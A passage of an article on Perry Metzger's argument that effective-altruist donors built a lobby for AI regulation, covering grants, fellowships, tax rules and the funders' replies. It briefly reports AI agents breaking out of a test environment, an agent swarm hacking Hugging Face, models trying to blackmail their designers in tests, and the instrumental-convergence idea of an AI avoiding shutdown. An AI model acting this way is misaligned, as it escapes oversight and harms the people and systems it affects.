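# Perry Metzger's critique of effective altruism funding in AI safety policy

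## Perry Metzger, Alliance for the Future and the funders he criticises

Perry Metzger is a computer scientist and entrepreneur who chairs Alliance for the Future (AFTF), a Washington nonprofit that campaigns against AI regulation it considers harmful. He argues that Open Philanthropy and other funders with ties to effective altruism have paid for a network of think tanks, fellows and advocates that presses governments to restrict AI. He believes the people who build and use AI need their own lobby.

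Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then to fund and carry them out. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. One of its causes is reducing existential risk from AI, which is the risk that an event such as loss of control over AI kills humanity or permanently ruins its future.

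The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk from AI seriously. The money created a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Whether this spending was a public service or a distortion of politics depends a good deal on how likely one thinks the danger is, and Metzger thinks it very unlikely.

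### Metzger's view of AI risk

According to Alliance for the Future's *About Us*, Metzger is the founder and chief executive of a "stealth" AI startup, one that does not yet advertise what it makes. He therefore has a commercial stake in how governments treat AI developers. He also writes a newsletter called Diminished Capacity.

Metzger's interest in the subject goes back decades. In May 2024, Theo Jaffee introduced him on the *Theo Jaffee Podcast* as an early proponent of extropianism. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A double feature on the Extropians* describes the extropians as an online group of libertarian technological optimists active in the 1990s. Prominent members included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did much to bring existential risk into academic debate.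 The dispute over AI doom is therefore partly between people from the same small group. The podcast episode had chapters on Yudkowsky, his Twitter disputes with Metzger, and why he became a "doomer".

Other chapters covered the usual arguments for AI doom, and they show that Metzger knows the technical case as well as the popular one. One argument was instrumental convergence, the thesis that an agent with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off, so a capable AI could be dangerous without malice. Another concerned the balance between offence and defence. On this argument, the spread of a technology that helps attackers more than defenders could be disastrous even if every AI system obeyed its user. Metzger and Jaffee also discussed whether belief in a coming superintelligence is a kind of eschatology, a doctrine of the end times.

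In print, Metzger has tended to answer the Hollywood version of AI risk. He signed Alliance for the Future's *Congress Should Set One AI Standard Before It Is Too Late*, an op-ed calling for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. He wrote that some fears about AI are legitimate, such as deepfake scams, but that states can already address these under their consumer protection, privacy, anti-discrimination, child protection and product safety laws. He argued that many of the new state laws address harms that are far-fetched or have never happened, and added that *The Terminator* was not a documentary. He compared AI with electricity, whose dangers filled newspapers in the 19th century, when nobody yet knew enough to write useful safety rules. If states had regulated broadly in the months after Edison's first practical bulb, he argued, they could have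 stopped electrification before anyone knew what a refrigerator or a washing machine would mean for ordinary families.

Metzger's argument depends mostly on this analogy, which suits harms that a society survives and learns from. Early electrical systems killed people, and engineers wrote safety codes in response. If an AI system escaped human control for good, there might be nobody left to write safety codes, so people who fear that outcome want rules in advance. Existing law has the same limitation, since most of it punishes or compensates after the damage. To defend his position, Metzger also needs the premise that such an outcome is too improbable to plan for, which he states in the op-ed without arguing for it.

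AFTF put the point more harshly in its March 2025 comments to the National Science Foundation and the White House science office, titled *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information*. It wrote that the extreme scenarios had no evidence behind them, and that people with ideological motives for restricting AI had seized on them, as had companies pursuing regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve established firms, for example by shutting out competitors. Economists call such a pairing "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and illegal distillers who both gained from bans on selling alcohol. Metzger and Jaffee had discussed the phrase the year before. AFTF also dismissed much of the experimental work on AI safety as rigged to produce the results the researchers wanted. It named no studies, so readers cannot check the charge.

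AFTF proposed punishing misuse and leaving the technology alone, as the law bans drunk driving but permits cars. It argued for waiting because AI was not yet widely deployed and there was little experience of real problems. This argument has dated. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The hack was nowhere near an extinction event, but legislators now have a real incident to consider as well as speculation.

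Metzger's hostility to the funders makes sense given this background. If the danger is unlikely and early rules have serious drawbacks, then money spent on alarming legislators does harm, however sincere the donors are. Someone who thinks the danger is more likely will see the same grants as overdue.

### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

The effective altruism movement, known for paying for malaria nets, also took up rogue AI. Alexander Berger, who has run the grantmaker since 2023, told Smith that its founders and staff were drawn to AI safety about ten years ago, when the subject seemed weird, because the possible outcome was enormous even though its probability was low.

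To illustrate the reasoning, suppose a $10 million research programme lowers by one in a million the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive. In expectation, it saves 8,000 lives at $1,250 each, a price few health charities can match. Many effective altruists also count the future generations who would otherwise never exist, which makes the expected number of lives saved vastly larger. They also favour neglected causes, because early funding tends to achieve more than money added to a crowded field.

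This argument already assumes long odds, so calling the scenario far-fetched does not defeat it. Two other objections are stronger. First, nobody can measure a change of one in a million, so the result depends on a guess. Second, the calculation leaves out the harm the programme could do if it is mistaken, for example if it led to laws that delay useful medicines. Metzger's comparison with electricity is an objection of the second kind.

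Berger also comes close to inviting a democratic objection. He told Smith that philanthropy is the right place for causes that have a strong ethical argument but no market behind them and would not win a majority of voters. Existential risk from AI seems to fit that description. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

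The money usually travels in stages. Moskovitz and Tuna put part of their fortune into Good Ventures, their foundation. Open Philanthropy's staff choose the fields, investigate possible recipients and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them. METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile of Open Philanthropy's co-founder, describes the organisation as the couple's primary philanthropic vehicle and one of the largest philanthropic funders of work to reduce AI risk. (METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, once had Karnofsky as an unpaid adviser.)

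Some grantees pass money on to other groups. Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million for research on AI governance to Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to effective altruism. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reports that Rethink Priorities in turn funded a new policy group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A legislator who met the institute's staff would have had to trace the money back two steps to find the original donor. Another new group in the article, Americans for Responsible Innovation, fits Metzger's account less well, because its co-founder Eric Gastfriend told Semafor that he was paying for it entirely himself.

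The organisation began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs and later became Open Philanthropy. It took its present name in November 2025, according to the online profile *Holden Karnofsky*. It has given away about $7 billion, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna, and was on course to give $2 billion in 2026, by Smith's account. These totals include global health and farm animal welfare, where it is a major funder, so they do not show how much it spends on AI or AI policy. In November 2025 it gave a single grant of $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Berger said that infrastructure of this sort would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

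Much more money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the planned stock market flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that a year would mean nearly $40 billion in annual donations. Smith expects Coefficient Giving, which Anthropic's executives favour, to be one of the two main channels for this money. Donors whose wealth comes from a leading AI company give a critic who suspects regulatory capture more to object to than Moskovitz's Facebook shares do. Berger rejects the description of his organisation as an "Anthropic Foundation".

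### Research, advocacy and lobbying

Metzger and other critics use "lobby" for any paid effort to shape policy, whereas US tax law limits it to attempts to influence particular legislation. Asking a senator to vote for a named bill is lobbying, and so is urging the public to call the senator about it. An essay arguing that governments should license the largest AI models is advocacy, and a study of whether chatbots help people make pathogens is research.

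A 501(c)(3) organisation, the ordinary form for a US charity or think tank, can offer its donors a tax deduction but in return may lobby only within limits. It can accept a vague rule that lobbying must not be a substantial part of its activities, or it can choose a numerical ceiling. The ceiling lets a charity that spends $500,000 a year use up to $100,000 of it for lobbying, and it never exceeds $1 million. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its social purpose, but its donors get no charitable deduction. Private foundations face the strictest rule. Any grant they earmark for lobbying is heavily taxed, though they may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying.

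Most of what Metzger objects to falls outside the narrow definition of lobbying. The law does not count as lobbying the funding of a research institute or of a Horizon fellow, a technology specialist whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service places in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. Such spending may still affect policy. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog credited most concrete progress on worst-case AI risks to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years", and gave controls on chip exports and the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI as possible examples. Berger told Smith that the experts whom philanthropy supports now are the kind regulators could later hire. Both men were describing influence on government, but not lobbying in the sense used in tax law. A low lobbying figure for these groups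 is therefore weak evidence against Metzger, though a large grant total is also weak evidence that anyone lobbied.

### Alliance for the Future

In its launch manifesto, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) described itself as a 501(c)(4), the less restricted form of nonprofit, and as the voice of ordinary users, builders and founders against a "well-funded opposition". It was founded as a counter-lobby, to oppose another group's influence on lawmakers.

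Accounts differ on who founded Alliance for the Future. The notes to The Dynamist's *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2023), a podcast episode of 1 August 2023, call Metzger the founder. The group launched publicly between late February and late April 2024. Its manifesto refers to the row over Google's Gemini image generator, which broke that February, as recent, and by 26 April the podcast Upstream (2024) was introducing Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer, as having "recently founded" the group. The news site Transformer also called Chau the founder. Jaffee called Metzger "co-founder and chairman", which would reconcile the two versions if Metzger was already working on the organisation in 2023 and Chau built its public operation the following year.

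Alliance for the Future (AFTF) lists two other board members besides Metzger, Jon Askonas and Guillaume Verdon. Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Verdon runs Extropic, an AI hardware company, and founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants faster technological progress and opposes regulating AI. At the launch, Chau distanced himself somewhat from e/acc and called AFTF the more practical of the two.

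Chau was the group's public face during its 2024 campaign against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In the same period, Transformer's *Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* collected his posts about Black people and women, including a claim that the United States is a "Black Supremacist country". Chau did not respond to the site's request for comment. AFTF now lists him among its alumni as former executive director, but gives no date or reason for his departure and lists no successor. The remaining team includes Neil Siefring, a former senior staffer in the House of Representatives, and Van Lindberg, an intellectual property lawyer.

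Much less is public about who funded AFTF than about who funded the groups Metzger criticises. AFTF's manifesto ended with an appeal for donations and named no donors. A 501(c)(4) must file an annual return showing its income and spending, but it can keep its donors' identities from the public. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, has published a searchable database of its grants.

Since 2025 AFTF has worked mostly on preemption. In *Alliance for the Future Urges Inclusion of AI Preemption in Reconciliation Bill*, Metzger praised the House for its preemption language and asked the Senate to keep it. This request was lobbying in the strict sense. On 23 October 2025 AFTF sent the White House science office six priorities for removing barriers to AI, the first being a single national framework. Tax law does not count this submission as lobbying because it concerned executive policy, not a bill.

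By March 2026, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) was posting in a milder tone than in its comments of the previous year. In one post, it wrote that worries about dignity, work and human agency deserve to be taken seriously. In another, *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*, it explained why it had joined a campaign for a temporary pause on certain state AI laws, and wrote that the question was how to govern AI, not whether to. Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group founded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, organised the letter, so on this issue the counter-lobby was following a far larger donor-funded network.

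## Metzger's case that grants built a lobby for AI regulation

Metzger argues that a few rich donors supply most of the money for work on AI risk and spend it on researchers, congressional fellows and advocates who share their view of the technology. He says that because lawmakers have few technical staff of their own, they take these people for independent experts and write rules on their advice. In his view, these rules burden people who build AI openly or on small budgets, and protect the largest companies from competition.

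Metzger has made the claim about donors himself. According to one contemporary's paraphrase, he was posting on Twitter in 2023 that EA billionaires had installed anti-AI policy in the European Union and might do the same in the United States, and that pro-AI groups should fight back. AFTF's manifesto and the writings of Brian Chau, its former director, supply other parts of the argument. Most of the evidence comes from journalists. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

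Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, both computer scientists, made some of the sharpest criticisms in that article. Venkatasubramanian helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They want Congress to concentrate on the harm that AI systems already do, such as bias and loss of privacy, and they fear that the funders are drawing attention away from regulating it. Neither is a natural ally of Metzger, who mostly considers such regulation unnecessary.

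### From donations to rules

The money is concentrated, though Alliance for the Future described it imprecisely. In its manifesto, the group wrote that the institutions behind proposals to slow AI had "billions of dollars in backing". Semafor reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023. Moskovitz's personal fortune does run to billions, nearly $19 billion by Bordelon's figure, but most of it has nothing to do with AI policy. Some groups also had other backers. Daniel Colson, who founded the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in 2023 to seek political ways to avoid an AI catastrophe, told Semafor that anonymous donors from technology and finance funded its launch.

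Raji told Bordelon that the recipients were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore much better coordinated than their critics. Semafor's reporter, Louise Matsakis, thought the new policy groups might disagree on specifics but belonged to one tradition, whose main concern is what happens if AI displaces humans as the most powerful entities on the planet. Chau thought the tradition could change. In *The past and future of AI safety*, he compared effective altruists to immigrants, who change the local culture and are changed by it, and wrote that the fight over California's SB 1047 had made them a different kind of group.

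The claim that lawmakers mistake advocates for neutral experts comes mainly from Venkatasubramanian, who told Bordelon that the network was "all kind of hidden" and that Congress might therefore adopt its policies without knowing about the conflicts of interest behind them. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Washington researcher on AI and biosecurity described a less deliberate process, in which policy staff heard about existential risk so constantly that they skipped asking whether it was real. The researcher spoke anonymously for fear of losing funding, and if that fear was reasonable, funders can discourage criticism without asking anyone to keep quiet.

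In 2023, the claim about competition concerned licensing, which would require a company to get government permission to work on advanced AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included licensing in a legislative framework. Raji argued that only a few companies could meet the conditions, so licences would entrench those companies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs only on companies with vast resources and so would help smaller rivals whose systems were less dangerous.

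Both can be right at different points in a company's life. Suppose a rule costs $5 million a year to obey and applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A start-up training $2 million models pays nothing and gains slightly on its larger rivals. If it later raises $150 million to challenge them, complying would use a thirtieth of that money each year, but would be a negligible expense for a company spending $10 billion. A licence is a worse obstacle than a fee, because officials can refuse it or take a year to decide.

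Levine's reply does not address a problem with open development. AFTF pointed out in its manifesto that training a large model such as Meta's Llama 2 can cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware, but that once a developer releases it, other people can adapt it without paying that cost again. A rule that makes developers responsible for what others do with a released model gives developers a reason to keep it private. The people who would have adapted it then lose the chance to do so, even though they fall below every threshold in the rule.

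OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy had links to both companies, so their disagreement does not fit a simple account in which its friends in industry wanted licences to shut out competitors.

Metzger's argument is compatible with the donors being honest. In the "Baptists and bootleggers" pairing, the Baptists believe what they preach, and Moskovitz and Tuna are Baptists on that reading.

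Bordelon's article also reports financial and personal ties that could support a less charitable reading. Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and the next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. When the article was published, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

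Levine called the idea of a financial motive misguided and said that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no equity. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy. If he keeps the promise, rules that favour Anthropic will not make him richer, but they would still give his philanthropy more to spend. Friendship and marriage can also affect whose advice a donor trusts.

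### The argument for a counter-lobby

AFTF inferred from this that opponents of AI regulation needed an organisation too. Its reasoning is familiar from the politics of trade tariffs. A person who uses a chatbot to fill in tax forms loses a little from any single restriction, so she has little reason to read the bill or visit her senator. Millions of these small losses may add up to more than the rule is worth, yet nobody comes to the hearing to complain. A donor who cares intensely about the subject can pay people to attend every hearing. AFTF offered to represent the people with the small losses.

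It also argued that the work was urgent because a crackdown is easier to prevent than to undo, citing nuclear power as its example. Chau drew the same comparison in CSPI Podcast's *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau* (2024). In his conversation with Jaffee, Metzger openly discussed why AFTF should be a nonprofit lobbying firm and how to convince legislators.

The complaint that builders had no voice was already doubtful in the year AFTF launched. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, along with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Charles Koch and some smaller start-ups, which had persuaded key lawmakers to soften their warnings about AI. AFTF's manifesto approvingly quoted Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The complaint was more plausible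 for ordinary users, but two of AFTF's three board members run AI companies, so it is better placed to speak for builders than for users.

In the manifesto, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) used examples from ordinary software to defend its preference for punishing misuse. If someone writes a C++ program to defraud a bank, the courts punish the fraudster and leave other C++ programmers alone. If someone runs a scam by email, nobody prosecutes the inventor of email. AFTF later developed the principle in a policy brief on pre-emption, where it contrasted an American tradition of holding individuals responsible for their own actions with European and Chinese attempts to control AI.

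The proposal rests on AFTF's description of AI as a process, a set of statistical methods for turning information and energy into output such as images or emails. In this view, almost every company will use such methods within decades, so licensing AI would be like licensing statistics. Officials would have to supervise the software and formulas of the whole economy.

This is a good argument against a general AI regulator, but a much weaker one against rules for the few companies that train the most powerful models, since officials can easily find those companies. AFTF's definition covers both a program that one engineer writes in a night and a model that costs a billion dollars, but a legislator can regulate the model without regulating the program.

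Punishment also requires an offender, and the crimes AFTF listed (fraud, identity theft and child pornography) all have one. But the donors worry most about accidents, in which a developer loses control of a system that nobody meant to misuse. Governments rarely rely on punishment alone for machines that can kill by accident. They license drivers and set safety standards for new cars as well as prosecuting drunk drivers.

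### The Horizon fellowship

The fellowship began as an Open Philanthropy programme. Consultants ran it until they set up a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022. Fellows receive training and mentoring in policy, and the programme matches them with a host for full-time work on AI or biosecurity. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 federal law, lets a nonprofit pay the salary of someone who works for a member of Congress or a federal agency.

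By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working in some of the offices that mattered most to AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who was promoting the licensing plan, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

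Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. The grant record agrees. Open Philanthropy (2022) put the sum at $2,869,940, awarded in January of that year, and listed 15 fellows with their hosts:

| Type of host | Fellows | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | 2 | Senator Heinrich; a Senate Commerce subcommittee |
| Federal agencies | 3 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; Department of Defense; Department of Health and Human Services |
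| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 10 | Brookings Institution (2); Carnegie Endowment (2); Center for Health Security (2); Center for Democracy and Technology; Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Center for Strategic and International Studies; Nuclear Threat Initiative |

The average of about $191,000 a fellow is not a salary, because the sum also covered grants to some of the hosts and the cost of running the programme. Two-thirds of the cohort went to think tanks and other nonprofits, and several fellows worked on pandemics and had little to do with AI. No fellow on the list was with Rounds, Young or Blumenthal, so those placements came later. Levine would not tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the number was "in flux". The published figure is therefore a minimum for the fellowship as a whole.

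Two specialists in government ethics objected to the arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest and said that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has policy interests or draft bills that might benefit its backers. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that was separate only in name.

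Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, or steer fellows to particular offices. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while its consultants ran the programme. Both pointed out that other organisations also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Zwetsloot added that offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would become unnecessary.

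The denial about screening needs a qualification. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said that it welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. This criterion was not a test of belief, since a person can be interested in catastrophe and conclude that it is unlikely, but it would still tend to attract people who were already worried.

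The fellows clearly had access. Open Philanthropy advertised that they would help with "drafting legislation", and photographs show at least two of them, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Their effect on policy is harder to establish. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and did little on AI. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law to support American chipmaking. The committee later hired that fellow permanently.

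Blumenthal's office is the best case for Metzger, since its spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan. Even there, Bordelon reported no instruction from Horizon or Open Philanthropy. The fellow's presence also does not show who thought of the licence. A senator who has decided to write an AI bill is likely to want a free AI specialist, so Blumenthal may have taken the fellow because he was already planning one.

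### Grants to think tanks

Much larger sums went to research institutions that lawmakers already consulted. According to Bordelon, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, and relied on Open Philanthropy for almost all its funding. The RAND Corporation received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received several grants, including one in 2020 for the work of Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

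Jason Matheny's career connects several of these institutions. He was CSET's founding director, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then became chief executive of RAND, where he could spend both 2023 grants at his discretion. In September 2023 he also joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. He recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

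In April 2023, the month of the first RAND grant, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott, who has ties to effective altruism, wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. That September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risk. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

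RAND's spokesperson said the proposal was confidential because it was unfinished, and that strict rules kept funders from influencing RAND's conclusions. CSET said it had complete control over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. CNAS said it took no institutional positions. These answers address the charge that the donor told researchers what to conclude, for which Bordelon had no direct evidence.

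Metzger's argument can hold without that charge. A funder who chooses people already worried about AI has no need to instruct them. If the money allows more of them to work in Washington, lawmakers will hear their view more often, even if every one of them is sincere and independent. Alstott may have written the same things he would have written without the grant. Judging the argument requires knowing how many people like him would have been working on AI policy in Washington without the grants, which can't be learned from a list of grants.

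AFTF's account of the funding focuses on a different recipient, the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 letter warning of extinction from AI. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, AFTF wrote that the center had written and co-sponsored the bill, and linked the center to three donors: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Chau published the same points in his newsletter under the heading *Need to Know*.

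Bordelon's reporting supports the link to Moskovitz, since Open Philanthropy gave the center $5.2 million in late 2022. The center registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023, according to Semafor. It fits Metzger's description better than RAND or Horizon does, because it took the donors' money and then openly promoted a particular bill. AFTF noted that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, so the donors' grantees were not its only advocates.

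Open Philanthropy later began to deal with government more directly. In March 2025 it hired Michael Brownlie as director of government relations. According to its profile of him, he had worked in Congress for two decades and had been chief of staff to Senator Kyrsten Sinema.

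## How the funders and AI safety organisations answer

No AI safety organisation appears to have answered Metzger by name. The closest to a reply is the 2024 Transformer article on Brian Chau, which disputed claims by Alliance for the Future (AFTF) about SB 1047. One of the claims it called false was that the bill would create a body with "police powers" that could jail developers for doing AI research. The article did not discuss who funds AI safety. Transformer's 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* disclosed that Coefficient Giving was the site's primary funder, though that does not show who funded it in 2024.

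The funders' answers are to the many other people who have now made the same charge. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the US military. Wang (2026), in the Stanford Review article *INVESTIGATION*, alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. On the left, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

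One safety group did reply publicly to a critic of this kind. In 2024 Neil Chilson attacked the Center for AI Policy's model bill in "The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI", published in the libertarian magazine Reason. The center's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill exempted harmless systems such as weather models, spared open-source projects the application fees, and let emergency powers lapse after two months unless the president approved them. He did not respond to the charge in Chilson's title.

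### Paying for what the market neglects

Coefficient Giving's main defence is that it pays for work that companies and governments neglect. Its chief executive, Berger, and its president, Oehlsen, made this argument in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* in 2025, shortly before the organisation changed its name. They describe protection against an AI catastrophe as a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it.

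Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the world is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would turn down a $1 billion safety programme that removed the risk, although the benefit to the world would be ten times the cost. Competition adds to the problem. Berger and Oehlsen write that many employees of the leading companies would like to move more cautiously but feel that rivals are speeding ahead anyway.

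Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies all donors gave roughly $450 million to $750 million to AI safety. Berger told Smith that government would not move as fast as philanthropy, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

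The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave him a good example. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026) reported that the chief scientist of Redwood Research and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating how its agents had broken out of a test environment. Redwood depends on philanthropic money, and it is hard to name a company that would have paid to have such a team ready in advance.

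The argument is weaker for policy advocacy. A grant that helps to pass a law burdens people who had no say in it, so its value depends on whether the law is good. Neglect also doesn't show that a danger is real, because markets spend nothing on imaginary dangers either, so Coefficient Giving needs evidence of the risk itself. In a 2025 post, it cited models that had tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests, the kind of experiment AFTF dismisses as rigged. It also cited a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists on certain laboratory troubleshooting tasks. Some models reached that level within months. But the forecast is a set of judgements, and Metzger could reject it without denying that the models had passed the test.

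Berger's view that philanthropy suits causes without majority support also applies less well to AI now. A Politico poll, cited by Forlini, found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This is compatible with the Seismic Foundation's finding that people rank the risk below other worries about AI, since many may believe in the danger and still worry more about their jobs.

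### Support for technological progress

Berger and Oehlsen also deny that their organisation opposes technology. They think AI will most likely turn out well, perhaps very well. Their organisation has funded the Nobel laureate David Baker's use of AI to design proteins for vaccines. It has also funded campaigns for skilled immigration, partly to bring AI talent to the United States. It leaves building more capable models to companies because the commercial rewards are already enormous.

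Some of the organisation's other grants support deregulation. Open Philanthropy (2025) wrote in its 6 November newsletter that its grantee California YIMBY had played a key role in passing SB 79, a state law that legalises apartment buildings near frequent public transport. A funder that favoured regulation by reflex would not have paid for that. But the example also supports Metzger's case, because it shows that grantees can change state law and that the funder counts this as success.

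Open Philanthropy also supported the Foundation for American Innovation, where AFTF board member Jon Askonas is a senior fellow. The grant is not evidence that he received any of the money, but his link to the funder is about as close as some of the links critics cite when they place people in an effective altruist network.

The two sides differ most clearly over the example of nuclear power. AFTF cites it to show that a crackdown is hard to undo. Berger and Oehlsen agree that nuclear regulation has gone too far, but they trace the crackdown to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which they blame partly on poor operational safety. The accident set off a public backlash, and by their account no new American plant came online for 30 years. On this view, early safety work protects an industry from accidents that lead to crackdowns. The example is better evidence for careful operation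 than for any particular law, because companies can operate carefully without being legally required to.

Berger and Oehlsen admit that safety rules can outlive their purpose, citing ethics boards that delay harmless research for months and environmental reviews that block clean energy. All their examples of excess come from outside AI, while most of their AI spending goes towards preventing the worst outcomes. Their support for vaccines and housing counters the charge that they are hostile to progress, but someone can favour both and still back a bad AI bill.

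### The complaint of a double standard

In 2024, Politico's Brendan Bordelon, who had investigated Open Philanthropy the year before, reported on the lobbying campaign by IBM, Meta and others. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that he presented industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as weird and possibly nefarious.

The 2024 article does not fully support this. Bordelon called the industry campaign an "influence web", named its wealthy backers and described how it had changed lawmakers' minds, much as he had done with Open Philanthropy. The complaint better describes how readers react. A senator knows what Nvidia sells and can discount its advice, but may never ask who funds a researcher at a university centre who looks disinterested. This is a reason for think tanks to disclose their donors prominently, but it does not show that donors without a product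 to sell distort policy more than companies do.

A commenter named Mike Levine, who shares a name with Open Philanthropy's spokesman, took the complaint further. He argued that blaming AI safety advocates for starting the conflict treats unregulated industry as normal and any attempt at oversight as an attack. This is a good reply to AFTF's description of itself as a defensive group, since companies had interests in AI policy long before anyone funded fellowships.

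AFTF can answer that it starts from a presumption of liberty. Americans may do what no law forbids, so whoever wants a new restriction has to justify it. That presumption favours Metzger in the argument over any particular bill, but it does not make the people who propose the bill aggressors.

### Disagreements inside the field

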